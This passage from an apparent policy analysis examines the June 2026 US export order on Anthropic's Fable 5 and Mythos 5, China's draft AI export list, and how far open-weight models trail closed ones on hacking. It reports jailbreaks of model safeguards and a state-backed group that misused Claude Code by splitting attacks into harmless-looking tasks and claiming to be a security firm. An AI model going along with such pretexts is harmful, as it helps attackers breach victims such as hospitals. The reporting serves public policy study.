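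The threat of another order would be credible even if nobody stated it, because the June order took effect so quickly. A court might strike down a new order, but a company about to launch a product can lose a lot of money waiting for the ruling.

The best test would be for a developer to decline the review and release a covered model anyway. The administration's description would be right if the developer suffered no consequences, and the critics would be right if an export order followed and officials cited no new danger. An order would be weaker evidence if officials had also found a serious risk, since the government could have restricted such a model without any framework.

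Several kinds of document would help in the meantime:

- **The framework itself** would show whether a developer must wait for an answer before releasing a model, and what happens if it does not.
- **Messages between officials and OpenAI in June** would show whether anyone mentioned export controls.
- **Records of the models that VandeHei describes as rejected** would show who made the decision. In a voluntary review, officials can advise against a release but cannot reject it.

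Based on public evidence, the government strongly influences when the largest American developers release their closed models, and it used that influence at least once after the June order. It is unknown whether a developer can safely refuse, because no refusal has become public since Anthropic's.

### The cryptography requests

Late in 2026 the government reportedly asked for restrictions at an earlier stage, on cryptography research and its results. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments private. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), after telling the government.

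The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

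It is not clear whether the companies paused. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using its AI systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The report does not establish whether he was responding to the NSA.

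In their joint statement, the two companies defended the research and announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

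The public does not know how serious the weaknesses are. In a statement the NSA published on 2 December, three government bodies said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the advances did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects many websites and banks. Soghoian (2026) collects other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. For example, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that another common standard, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers may use that word for any attack that takes less work than the designers intended, even an impractical one.

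#### Restricting a finding instead of a model

Restricting a finding affects far fewer people than restricting a model. The June order stopped customers from using Fable 5 for spreadsheets as well as exploits, whereas almost nobody loses a useful service when a company withholds a mathematical result.

A finding is also much harder to control than a model once it gets out. It may fit in a few pages or a short conversation, and whoever learns it can use it without the model. Nobody can switch it off as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Even if a finding is kept secret, somebody else may make the same discovery. A customer might do so with the same model, so the companies have to restrict what their models will help with as well as who can read the results. They cannot stop a foreign laboratory from making the discovery with its own model.

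The missing length check in the hospital program is also easier to fix, because a researcher who finds it can tell the program's maker privately, and the maker can correct it. A widely used kind of cryptography has no single maker, so banks, phone companies, browser developers and governments all have to replace it in their own systems. Nobody could give all of them the details without also informing attackers.

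As a compromise, the government did not name the weaknesses but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings do not affect the new US standards, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Soghoian warns that under this kind of secrecy, people who do not know which systems are at risk may panic and rush their upgrades, which can take important services offline. He also asks whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, already knew about the weaknesses and did not disclose them. There is no public evidence that it did.

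An order to keep the findings secret would raise different legal questions from the June order. An employee who explained an unpublished attack to a foreign colleague would clearly be passing on information, so the government would not have to argue that using a hosted model is an export. It would still have to show that export rules control that information. Stopping a company from publishing mathematics would also face a stronger free-speech objection than restricting model weights, because people read mathematical papers to learn their authors' ideas. If the NSA made a request instead, as the reports describe, it would not have had to defend either point in court.

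## How do China and US allies treat access to these models?

In October 2026, China proposed controls on exporting its most capable AI technology but said foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet. The June order, by contrast, cut off foreign users of two American models whose weights Anthropic had never published. It made no exception for US allies, who lost access to both models on the same night as everyone else.

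### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the Chinese proposal on 16 October in Announcement No. 48. The announcement contains a draft list, which has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, and a registration duty that began the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. Companies could export restricted technologies only with a licence. Of the 40 technologies, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biotechnology. The AI items cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

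Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export anything on the draft list, and the duty extends to exports that they had begun but not finished by 16 October. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- a company licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity;
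- the ministry requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

Exporters report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate value. They have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement describes no approval step, so this is a reporting duty, not a licence requirement. But the last item on the list lets the ministry extend the duty to new cases without rewriting the announcement, a power a little like the is-informed letter.

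The third item would cover a sale like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, if the company's technology were on the list. Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Southern Window*, considers that case a major reason for the new controls. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. A registration requirement would inform officials of such a sale before it went through.

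The spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, however, called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The spokesperson said the AI controls were meant partly to stop dangerous technology from spreading, and the solar controls were needed because solar technology has spread into sensitive fields such as defence and aerospace. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the AI proposals as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington.

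### Which models would need a licence?

Rong reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same threshold as in the AI Diffusion Rule;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

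Like the Diffusion Rule's threshold, the first two tests measure size rather than danger and will go out of date. The ranking test will not go out of date, because it always covers the current top ten models. But a model's rank depends on which benchmarks the ministry uses, and it can change even if the model does not. A company might need a licence in March but not in June because competitors had released better models.

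DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why the third test matters. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is under the limit, but Rong places it in the world's top ten.

Two further tests, which apply to models of any size, depend on training data. A model that is trained on China's "core data" and then offers a service would be prohibited, and one trained on "important data" would be restricted. Both terms are legal categories for data that affects national security.

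Under separate tests for agents, an agent technology would be restricted if, for instance, it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the subtasks. It could also be restricted if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools. If a company built such an agent specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, the technology would move from the restricted list to the prohibited list.

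These tests are relevant to hacking, although they do not mention it. Taking over AISI's best-known simulated company network requires 32 steps, so an agent that can do this reliably is probably good enough at planning to be covered by the draft. But the draft might also cover an agent that plans a company's deliveries.

### The two hacking items

The draft would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven "malicious code generation and mutation" and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. "Mutation" presumably means rewriting malicious code so that security software no longer recognises it. The spokesperson said that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger China and other countries if terrorists or criminals obtained it.

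For the hospital's letter-scanning program, technology for finding the missing length check would be restricted, and technology for writing malware to lock the hospital's files would be prohibited. The script that takes over the hospital's server is harder to classify because it is an attack program, but professional testers also write such scripts.

The spokesperson said that most of the 40 technologies have specific technical thresholds, but gave none for either hacking item. The spokesperson also didn't say whether these two items cover only systems built for hacking or also general models that are good at it. The US rules on hacking tools apply only to "specially designed" items, which probably excludes a model like Fable 5. If the Chinese items have no such limit, they could apply to any leading coding model.

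### What happens to open-weight models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and the draft mostly lets them continue. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For AI technology that a company is about to open-source, the spokesperson promised automatic licences, which would let companies export almost as soon as they file the paperwork.

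Rong applies the tests to several current models:

| Model | Which test it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | None on the open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | None on the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | World top ten | None, because the full weights are public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Restricted, because the model is closed |

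Of these four models, the draft would restrict only the one that foreigners cannot already download. Requiring a licence for public weights would achieve nothing.

Early evidence suggests that the registration duty has not stopped new releases. *What is the "China AI ban" about?* (translated title), an article by the state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The account was arguing that China remains open, so it had reason to pick cases that went smoothly. In the same week, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

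The draft is harder to apply to a future model that writes exploits as well as Mythos 5 does. Until its developer publishes the weights, the model is not in the public domain, so the exclusion does not apply. If the ministry counted it only as a powerful large model or as a tool for discovering vulnerabilities, the developer could expect an automatic licence. But if the ministry decided that it contained technology for generating malicious code, which is prohibited, the developer could not get a licence at all. The draft could therefore allow almost every open-weight release and still give Beijing grounds to stop the most dangerous ones. Whether Beijing would use those grounds may depend on how it weighs the danger against the influence that Chinese developers gain from free models.

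### Using a model and moving it

For closed models, the spokesperson said, the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If the German maker of the hospital program wanted to check its code with a restricted Chinese model, it could send the code over the internet, through an app or programming interface, and the model's developer would not need a licence. The developer would need one to install the model on the German company's own servers, because the weights would then leave China. If the developer put the model on its own cloud servers in Frankfurt, it could get an automatic licence, since it would still control the machines. The controls don't cover small versions that run on a customer's own device.

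This is close to the position that BIS took on cloud services before June 2026. The Chinese ministry has explicitly stated the principle for AI models, while Lutnick only implied it in his letter to Anthropic.

The principle also makes commercial sense for China, whose developers want foreign customers. But it leaves an obvious security gap, because the draft does not stop a foreign attacker from opening an account with a developer and using its restricted model to look for flaws. The developer would have to stop the attacker with its own safeguards.

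### How the Chinese draft compares with the June order

| | June order | China's draft list |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Two named models, including their use over the internet | Transfers of listed technology out of China, but not use over the internet |
| Threshold | None | For large models, 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten, with separate tests for training data and agents |
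| Who is barred | Every foreign person, including those in the United States | Everyone abroad, for prohibited technology; recipients without a licensed supplier, for restricted technology |
| How the government made it | A letter to one company, in force at once | A draft from two ministries, with a month for public comment |
| Whether a company can appeal | Only on narrow grounds, because ECRA rules out ordinary court review | A company can contest a licensing decision, but not the list itself |

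The two countries differ over whom they bar, which would matter most to employees. Under the June order, an Indian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco could not use Fable 5 without a licence. An Indian engineer working on a restricted model in Beijing would not meet any of China's three specific triggers for registration, though the ministry could add such a case by notice.

The Chinese ministry handled procedure better, although its draft was a planned revision and the US order was an emergency measure. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026. Two participating lawyers from the firm Dacheng told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical tests changed as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The lawyers still wanted clearer operating instructions. Any Chinese developer can read the draft and estimate whether it will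 need a licence, whereas Anthropic's competitors could not tell from the June order which of their own models might be next. But the ministry imposed the registration duty without a comment period, just as BIS issued its letter without one.

China's technology export regulations let a company ask for a review of a licensing decision or sue over it, which is more than ECRA gives Anthropic. This right of appeal is probably weaker in practice than in law, because Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party and a company that challenged the government on national security would have little hope of winning. An American company has a better chance, as Anthropic's partial success against the Pentagon suggests.

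Yuyuan Tantian argues more broadly that the United States sorts countries into friends and rivals, while China regulates the act of exporting, whoever the customer is. That description of US policy fits the AI Diffusion Rule, with its three tiers of countries, but not the June order, which treated Canada and Russia alike. And China's draft isn't neutral between countries. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports needed for joint projects by members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes.

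### What the June order meant for US allies

The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed companies from 18 partner countries, including Britain, to receive the weights of the most advanced American models without a licence. Seventeen months after BIS published the rule, a British bank could not use Fable 5 even for routine work such as tidying a spreadsheet.

Allies also had to wait while some American organizations regained access. After the letter of 26 June, a British engineer at an American bank on the list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again, but her former colleagues at a bank in London could not. Even after the order ended, access to Mythos 5 abroad depended on talks between Anthropic and US officials.

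These talks can go badly. Before the June order, Anthropic cut off access to Mythos for a telecommunications company in South Korea, a US treaty ally. It did so without an export order, so neither the company nor its government had a formal decision to contest.

#### A tester that can lose the model

Allies also do some of the safety testing of American models. AISI, whose testers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, is part of the British government and therefore a foreign person under the EAR. From 12 June, the terms of the order required Anthropic to get a US licence before letting AISI's testers use either model.

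A tester that loses access to a model keeps its earlier results but cannot check whether a newly reported jailbreak works, or whether the developer's repair stops it. Both questions were in dispute in June. AISI's answers would have been useful to Washington as well as London, because AISI knew the safeguards well and had no part in the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration.

AISI's skill gives American developers a reason to keep inviting it to test their models, but they don't have to. Under both Anthropic's commitments of 30 June and Executive Order 14409, US officials get access first. Even if a developer counts AISI among the order's "other trusted partners", British testers could start a month after the NSA. An export order issued during that month could keep them from starting at all.

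The European Union has more formal power but faces the same difficulty. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, request access to them and fine providers that refuse. The Commission can use those powers against a company that wants to sell in Europe without submitting to scrutiny, but can't force a company to offer a model there when the company's own government forbids it.

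#### Models that nobody can withdraw

An ally can protect itself from another sudden loss of access by keeping a model on its own computers. The maker of the hospital program could download an open-weight model, run it in Munich and use it to search for missing length checks, regardless of what the US or Chinese government later decided. The company would give up some capability, because open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by some months.

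The company would also have to run the model securely, without the monitoring that a hosted service provides. And it would still depend on the Chinese government to allow the export of the next version. If China prohibited that, the copy in Munich would keep working, but attackers with access to newer models would have a growing advantage over the company.

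## Do these restrictions make cyberattacks less likely?

Restricting a hosted model can make cyberattacks less likely for some months if defenders keep the model and attackers can't get an equally good one elsewhere. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone, including defenders, and by the autumn anyone could download a Chinese model that writes complete exploits. There is no public evidence that the order prevented or caused an attack during its 18 days.

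### What a delay is worth

Suppose a criminal gang wants to break into the hospital that uses the letter-scanning program. Without a capable model, the gang needs an expert to find the missing length check and write the takeover script, but an ordinary programmer might manage it using a model as good as Mythos 5 that has no safeguards. Keeping such a model from the gang leaves the flaw in place, but every month of delay gives the maker time to add the check and the hospital time to install the new version.

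Anthropic reasoned the same way when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first through Project Glasswing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who opposes the June order, concedes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an export control can provide "friction and time", but he denies that this amounts to safety.

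In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a security company. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. A government might want to limit access to prevent such attacks, but the case also shows that a provider can detect misuse and close accounts while the model stays on its own servers.

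A restriction might also make developers take safeguards more seriously. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the June order, and its competitors could see the consequences of one jailbreak. But the order applied to a model with unusually strong safeguards, while models that would do the same repair work without a jailbreak stayed on sale. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". A developer that believes him may make its next model worse at repairing software, and so less useful to defenders such as hospitals.

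### How far behind are open-weight models?

Denying attackers access to Fable 5 does little to prevent cyberattacks if they can download an equally capable model. Anthropic had already shown that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from the jailbreak. The effect of the restrictions depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do what only the best closed models can do now.

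Estimates vary with the test. The table combines AISI's results with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
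| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks may flatter open models, perhaps because their developers can train on the questions.

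Even a gap of a few months can matter a great deal if an important ability appears during it. In July, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3, before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not reach full control on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. On AISI's 32-step company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. So in early summer, restricting the best closed models could have denied attackers capabilities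 they could not get from models available for download.

That advantage did not last long. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of triggering known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 ranked below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but above the other models Z.ai tested. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside testers also rate the model highly, with CAISI calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

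GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China put the cost of removing such safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

On this evidence, if the June order had stayed in force, it would have delayed attackers' access to a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview by perhaps three or four months. The order would still have had some value after that, because Mythos 5 is somewhat better than Mythos Preview.

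Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt on its company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far.

### Defenders lose the tool too

On 14 June, two days after the order was issued, security experts published an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to lift the order. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, counted more than 100 signatories, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, and the number soon approached 150. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models, including open ones, for security audits. The signatories considered it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a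 good reason while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging AI risks.

If other models can do the same work, defenders can switch to them and lose little, which weakens the claim that the restrictions hurt defenders. Stamos was more precise about the models' abilities in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and was especially good at writing exploits, so the partners who had Mythos 5 did lose something.

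Fable 5's customers lost less, since its safeguards already blocked most searches for vulnerabilities. Stamos said it was lucky that companies hadn't had time to build Fable 5 into important systems. But he also said that defenders want such models for other work, such as detecting intruders, and that Fable 5 had looked very good for that.

The letter's two claims are easier to reconcile if attackers and defenders need different things from a model. The gang needs only one flaw that gets it into the hospital's network, and a weaker model may be enough to find it. The program's maker has to find as many flaws as possible, so a better model helps it more. The gang will also ignore an export order that the maker obeys.

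#### An example with invented figures

Suppose a group of widely used programs contains 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos 5 could find, and attackers will get an equally good model in six months. Defenders who keep access to the model fix 100 flaws a month, so 400 remain when the attackers get theirs. Defenders who lose access fix 40 a month with weaker tools, so 760 remain.

The restriction looks harmful here partly because it doesn't delay attackers, who wait six months with or without it. That is realistic only if the model's safeguards would have kept them from using it anyway. The table uses different assumptions, again with invented figures.

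| What happens | Flaws fixed per month | Months until attackers have the model | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep the model and its safeguards hold | 100 | 6 | 400 |
| Everyone loses the model | 40 | 6 | 760 |
| The model stays on sale and attackers jailbreak it after a month | 100 | 1 | 900 |
| Only vetted defenders keep the model | 80 | 6 | 520 |
| Everyone loses the model, which delays attackers by nine more months | 40 | 15 | 400 |

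Withdrawing the model from everyone leaves fewer flaws than continuing to sell it if attackers would soon have jailbroken it. If its safeguards would have held, the restriction has to delay attackers by nine more months just to offset the slower repairs.

The assumed gap between 100 and 40 fixes a month may be too large, and it matters as much as the delay. Finding a flaw often takes less time than fixing it. By late May, Krikorian notes, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them. If a shortage of people held defenders to 50 fixes a month even with the best model, losing access to it would leave 760 flaws unfixed instead of 700. Well-staffed projects gain more from such a model. In a single release, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found.

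The example also assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that all flaws are equally serious. Stamos thinks it is unclear whether defenders can eventually find and fix all the flaws, or whether better models will keep finding more. If better models do keep finding more, a head start of a few months is worth less, and defenders need good models permanently.

The June order was in effect only briefly, so it probably did little direct harm. At the rates in the example, 18 days without the model would mean 36 fewer fixes.

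### Patches and the race to install them

Attackers can use a published fix to locate a vulnerability before everyone has installed the fix. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends the finished update to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

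Restricting hosted models might stop an attacker from finding an undiscovered flaw and keeping it secret. But an order like June's would also stop foreign researchers from using the models to find the flaw first. Once a fix is public, such an order can do little, because attackers can use an open-weight model to develop an attack from the fix. Users' protection then depends on getting the update quickly.

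A licence requirement for Fable 5 would not have prevented two documented attacks that used open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

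Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article answers that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

### Would it stop a determined state?

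A foreign intelligence service has more ways to get a model than a gang does. It can open accounts under false names, steal the weights, or train its own model on the original model's answers. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China found that China was extracting abilities from American models through "industrial-scale fraud". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to do this. Anthropic's existing ban on people in China using its products had not kept them out.

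The June order did not make the weights harder to steal, and it could not affect models that China keeps private. According to the open letter, the Chinese government probably has abilities beyond those of the public models.

Defenders of restriction can reply that imperfect obstacles still help, since a provider can close a false account and may notice the large number of questions needed to copy a model. But these obstacles do more to stop criminals and poorer states than to stop a major intelligence service with patience and money. The June order was therefore least likely to reduce the danger that Lutnick named in it, foreign military intelligence.

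In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to restrict access anyway. Developers can usually promise only that jailbreaks will be rare or that copying will take time, and he doubts that a security official will accept such promises.

### Do sudden cut-offs push users to Chinese models?

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the June order left foreign users with two options. They can build on American models that they might lose at any time, or on domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are somewhat less capable. Stamos expects companies, including American ones, to keep at least an open-weight model in reserve. Many companies have never tested what their systems would do if their main model became unavailable.

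*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) interprets several launches within days of the order as a reaction to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promising borderless access, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". The order may have influenced the advertising, but training a leading model takes longer than a few days.

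The wider shift to Chinese models also began earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

According to the House chairmen's report of 20 November, as covered in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

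The chairmen compare this dependence to the spread of Huawei equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They attribute the dependence to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American models, and do not list the June order as a cause. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for tasks such as customer service, coding and taking inventory. An 18-day loss of Fable 5 would hardly have affected these tasks.

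It is also unclear how much using Chinese models makes cyberattacks more likely. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They warn that Chinese models may still behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. When a company switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one, the provider can no longer monitor its use, and the same is true when an attacker switches. The argument about cut-offs is therefore strongest as a warning about repeated orders, which would give foreign customers a good reason to leave. One short order probably moved few users.

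### Alternatives

**Access for vetted defenders** does best in the invented example if safeguards are weak, because most repairs continue while attackers wait. It also has the best record. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws before Fasano and colleagues judged that similarly capable models had reached attackers. Deciding whom to admit is difficult. A short list leaves out small open-source projects and rural hospitals, but each new member is another possible source of leaks, as the quarrel over the South Korean company showed. Stamos wanted the government to focus on getting the models to more American defenders.

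Export controls on model weights would guard against theft, the most damaging kind of loss, while leaving defenders free to use hosted models. They also rest on firmer law than the June order. But they help only while the weights are secret. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. American controls on weights also do not apply to a model that Z.ai trained in China.

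Controls on chips affect Z.ai because they can make training and running large models slower and more expensive. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Tight controls also haven't been tested, because China bought large numbers of advanced chips legally and smuggled others, according to the House Select Committee on China.

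Chip controls act slowly and do not stop an attacker from running an existing model. The best open models are too large for a home computer, so most attackers have to rent servers, and the companies that rent them out could watch for misuse. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* favours focusing more on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring than on chips. Monitoring rented servers would not work indefinitely, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within about a year.

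**A statute with published tests and a right of appeal** would set rules for when the government could restrict access to a model, but would not restrict access by itself. Rasser proposes an independent agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside experts checking the results. In an emergency, the agency could review a specific danger within 72 hours and impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days, and the developer could challenge it in court.

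The remedy would depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency might require a repair and monitoring. It would order a shutdown only for an acute threat. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's finding, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale while the company trained its new classifier. Stamos would aim such rules at the ability to build complete exploits, because finding bugs has become easy. That would fit the evidence from June, when exploit-writing set the Mythos models apart.

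An agency of this kind would need more staff than the government has now. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites proposals for $84 million to $100 million a year. Leicht would give much of the testing to independent evaluators so that intelligence agencies are not the only ones with the expertise. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, because he expects officials to gain more informal control over AI companies in the meantime.

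Stamos doubts that regulating American models will have the effect people want, since attackers can turn to open-weight ones. With a statute, defenders would know in advance what could make them lose access to a model and how they could regain it, but attackers could still use open-weight models.
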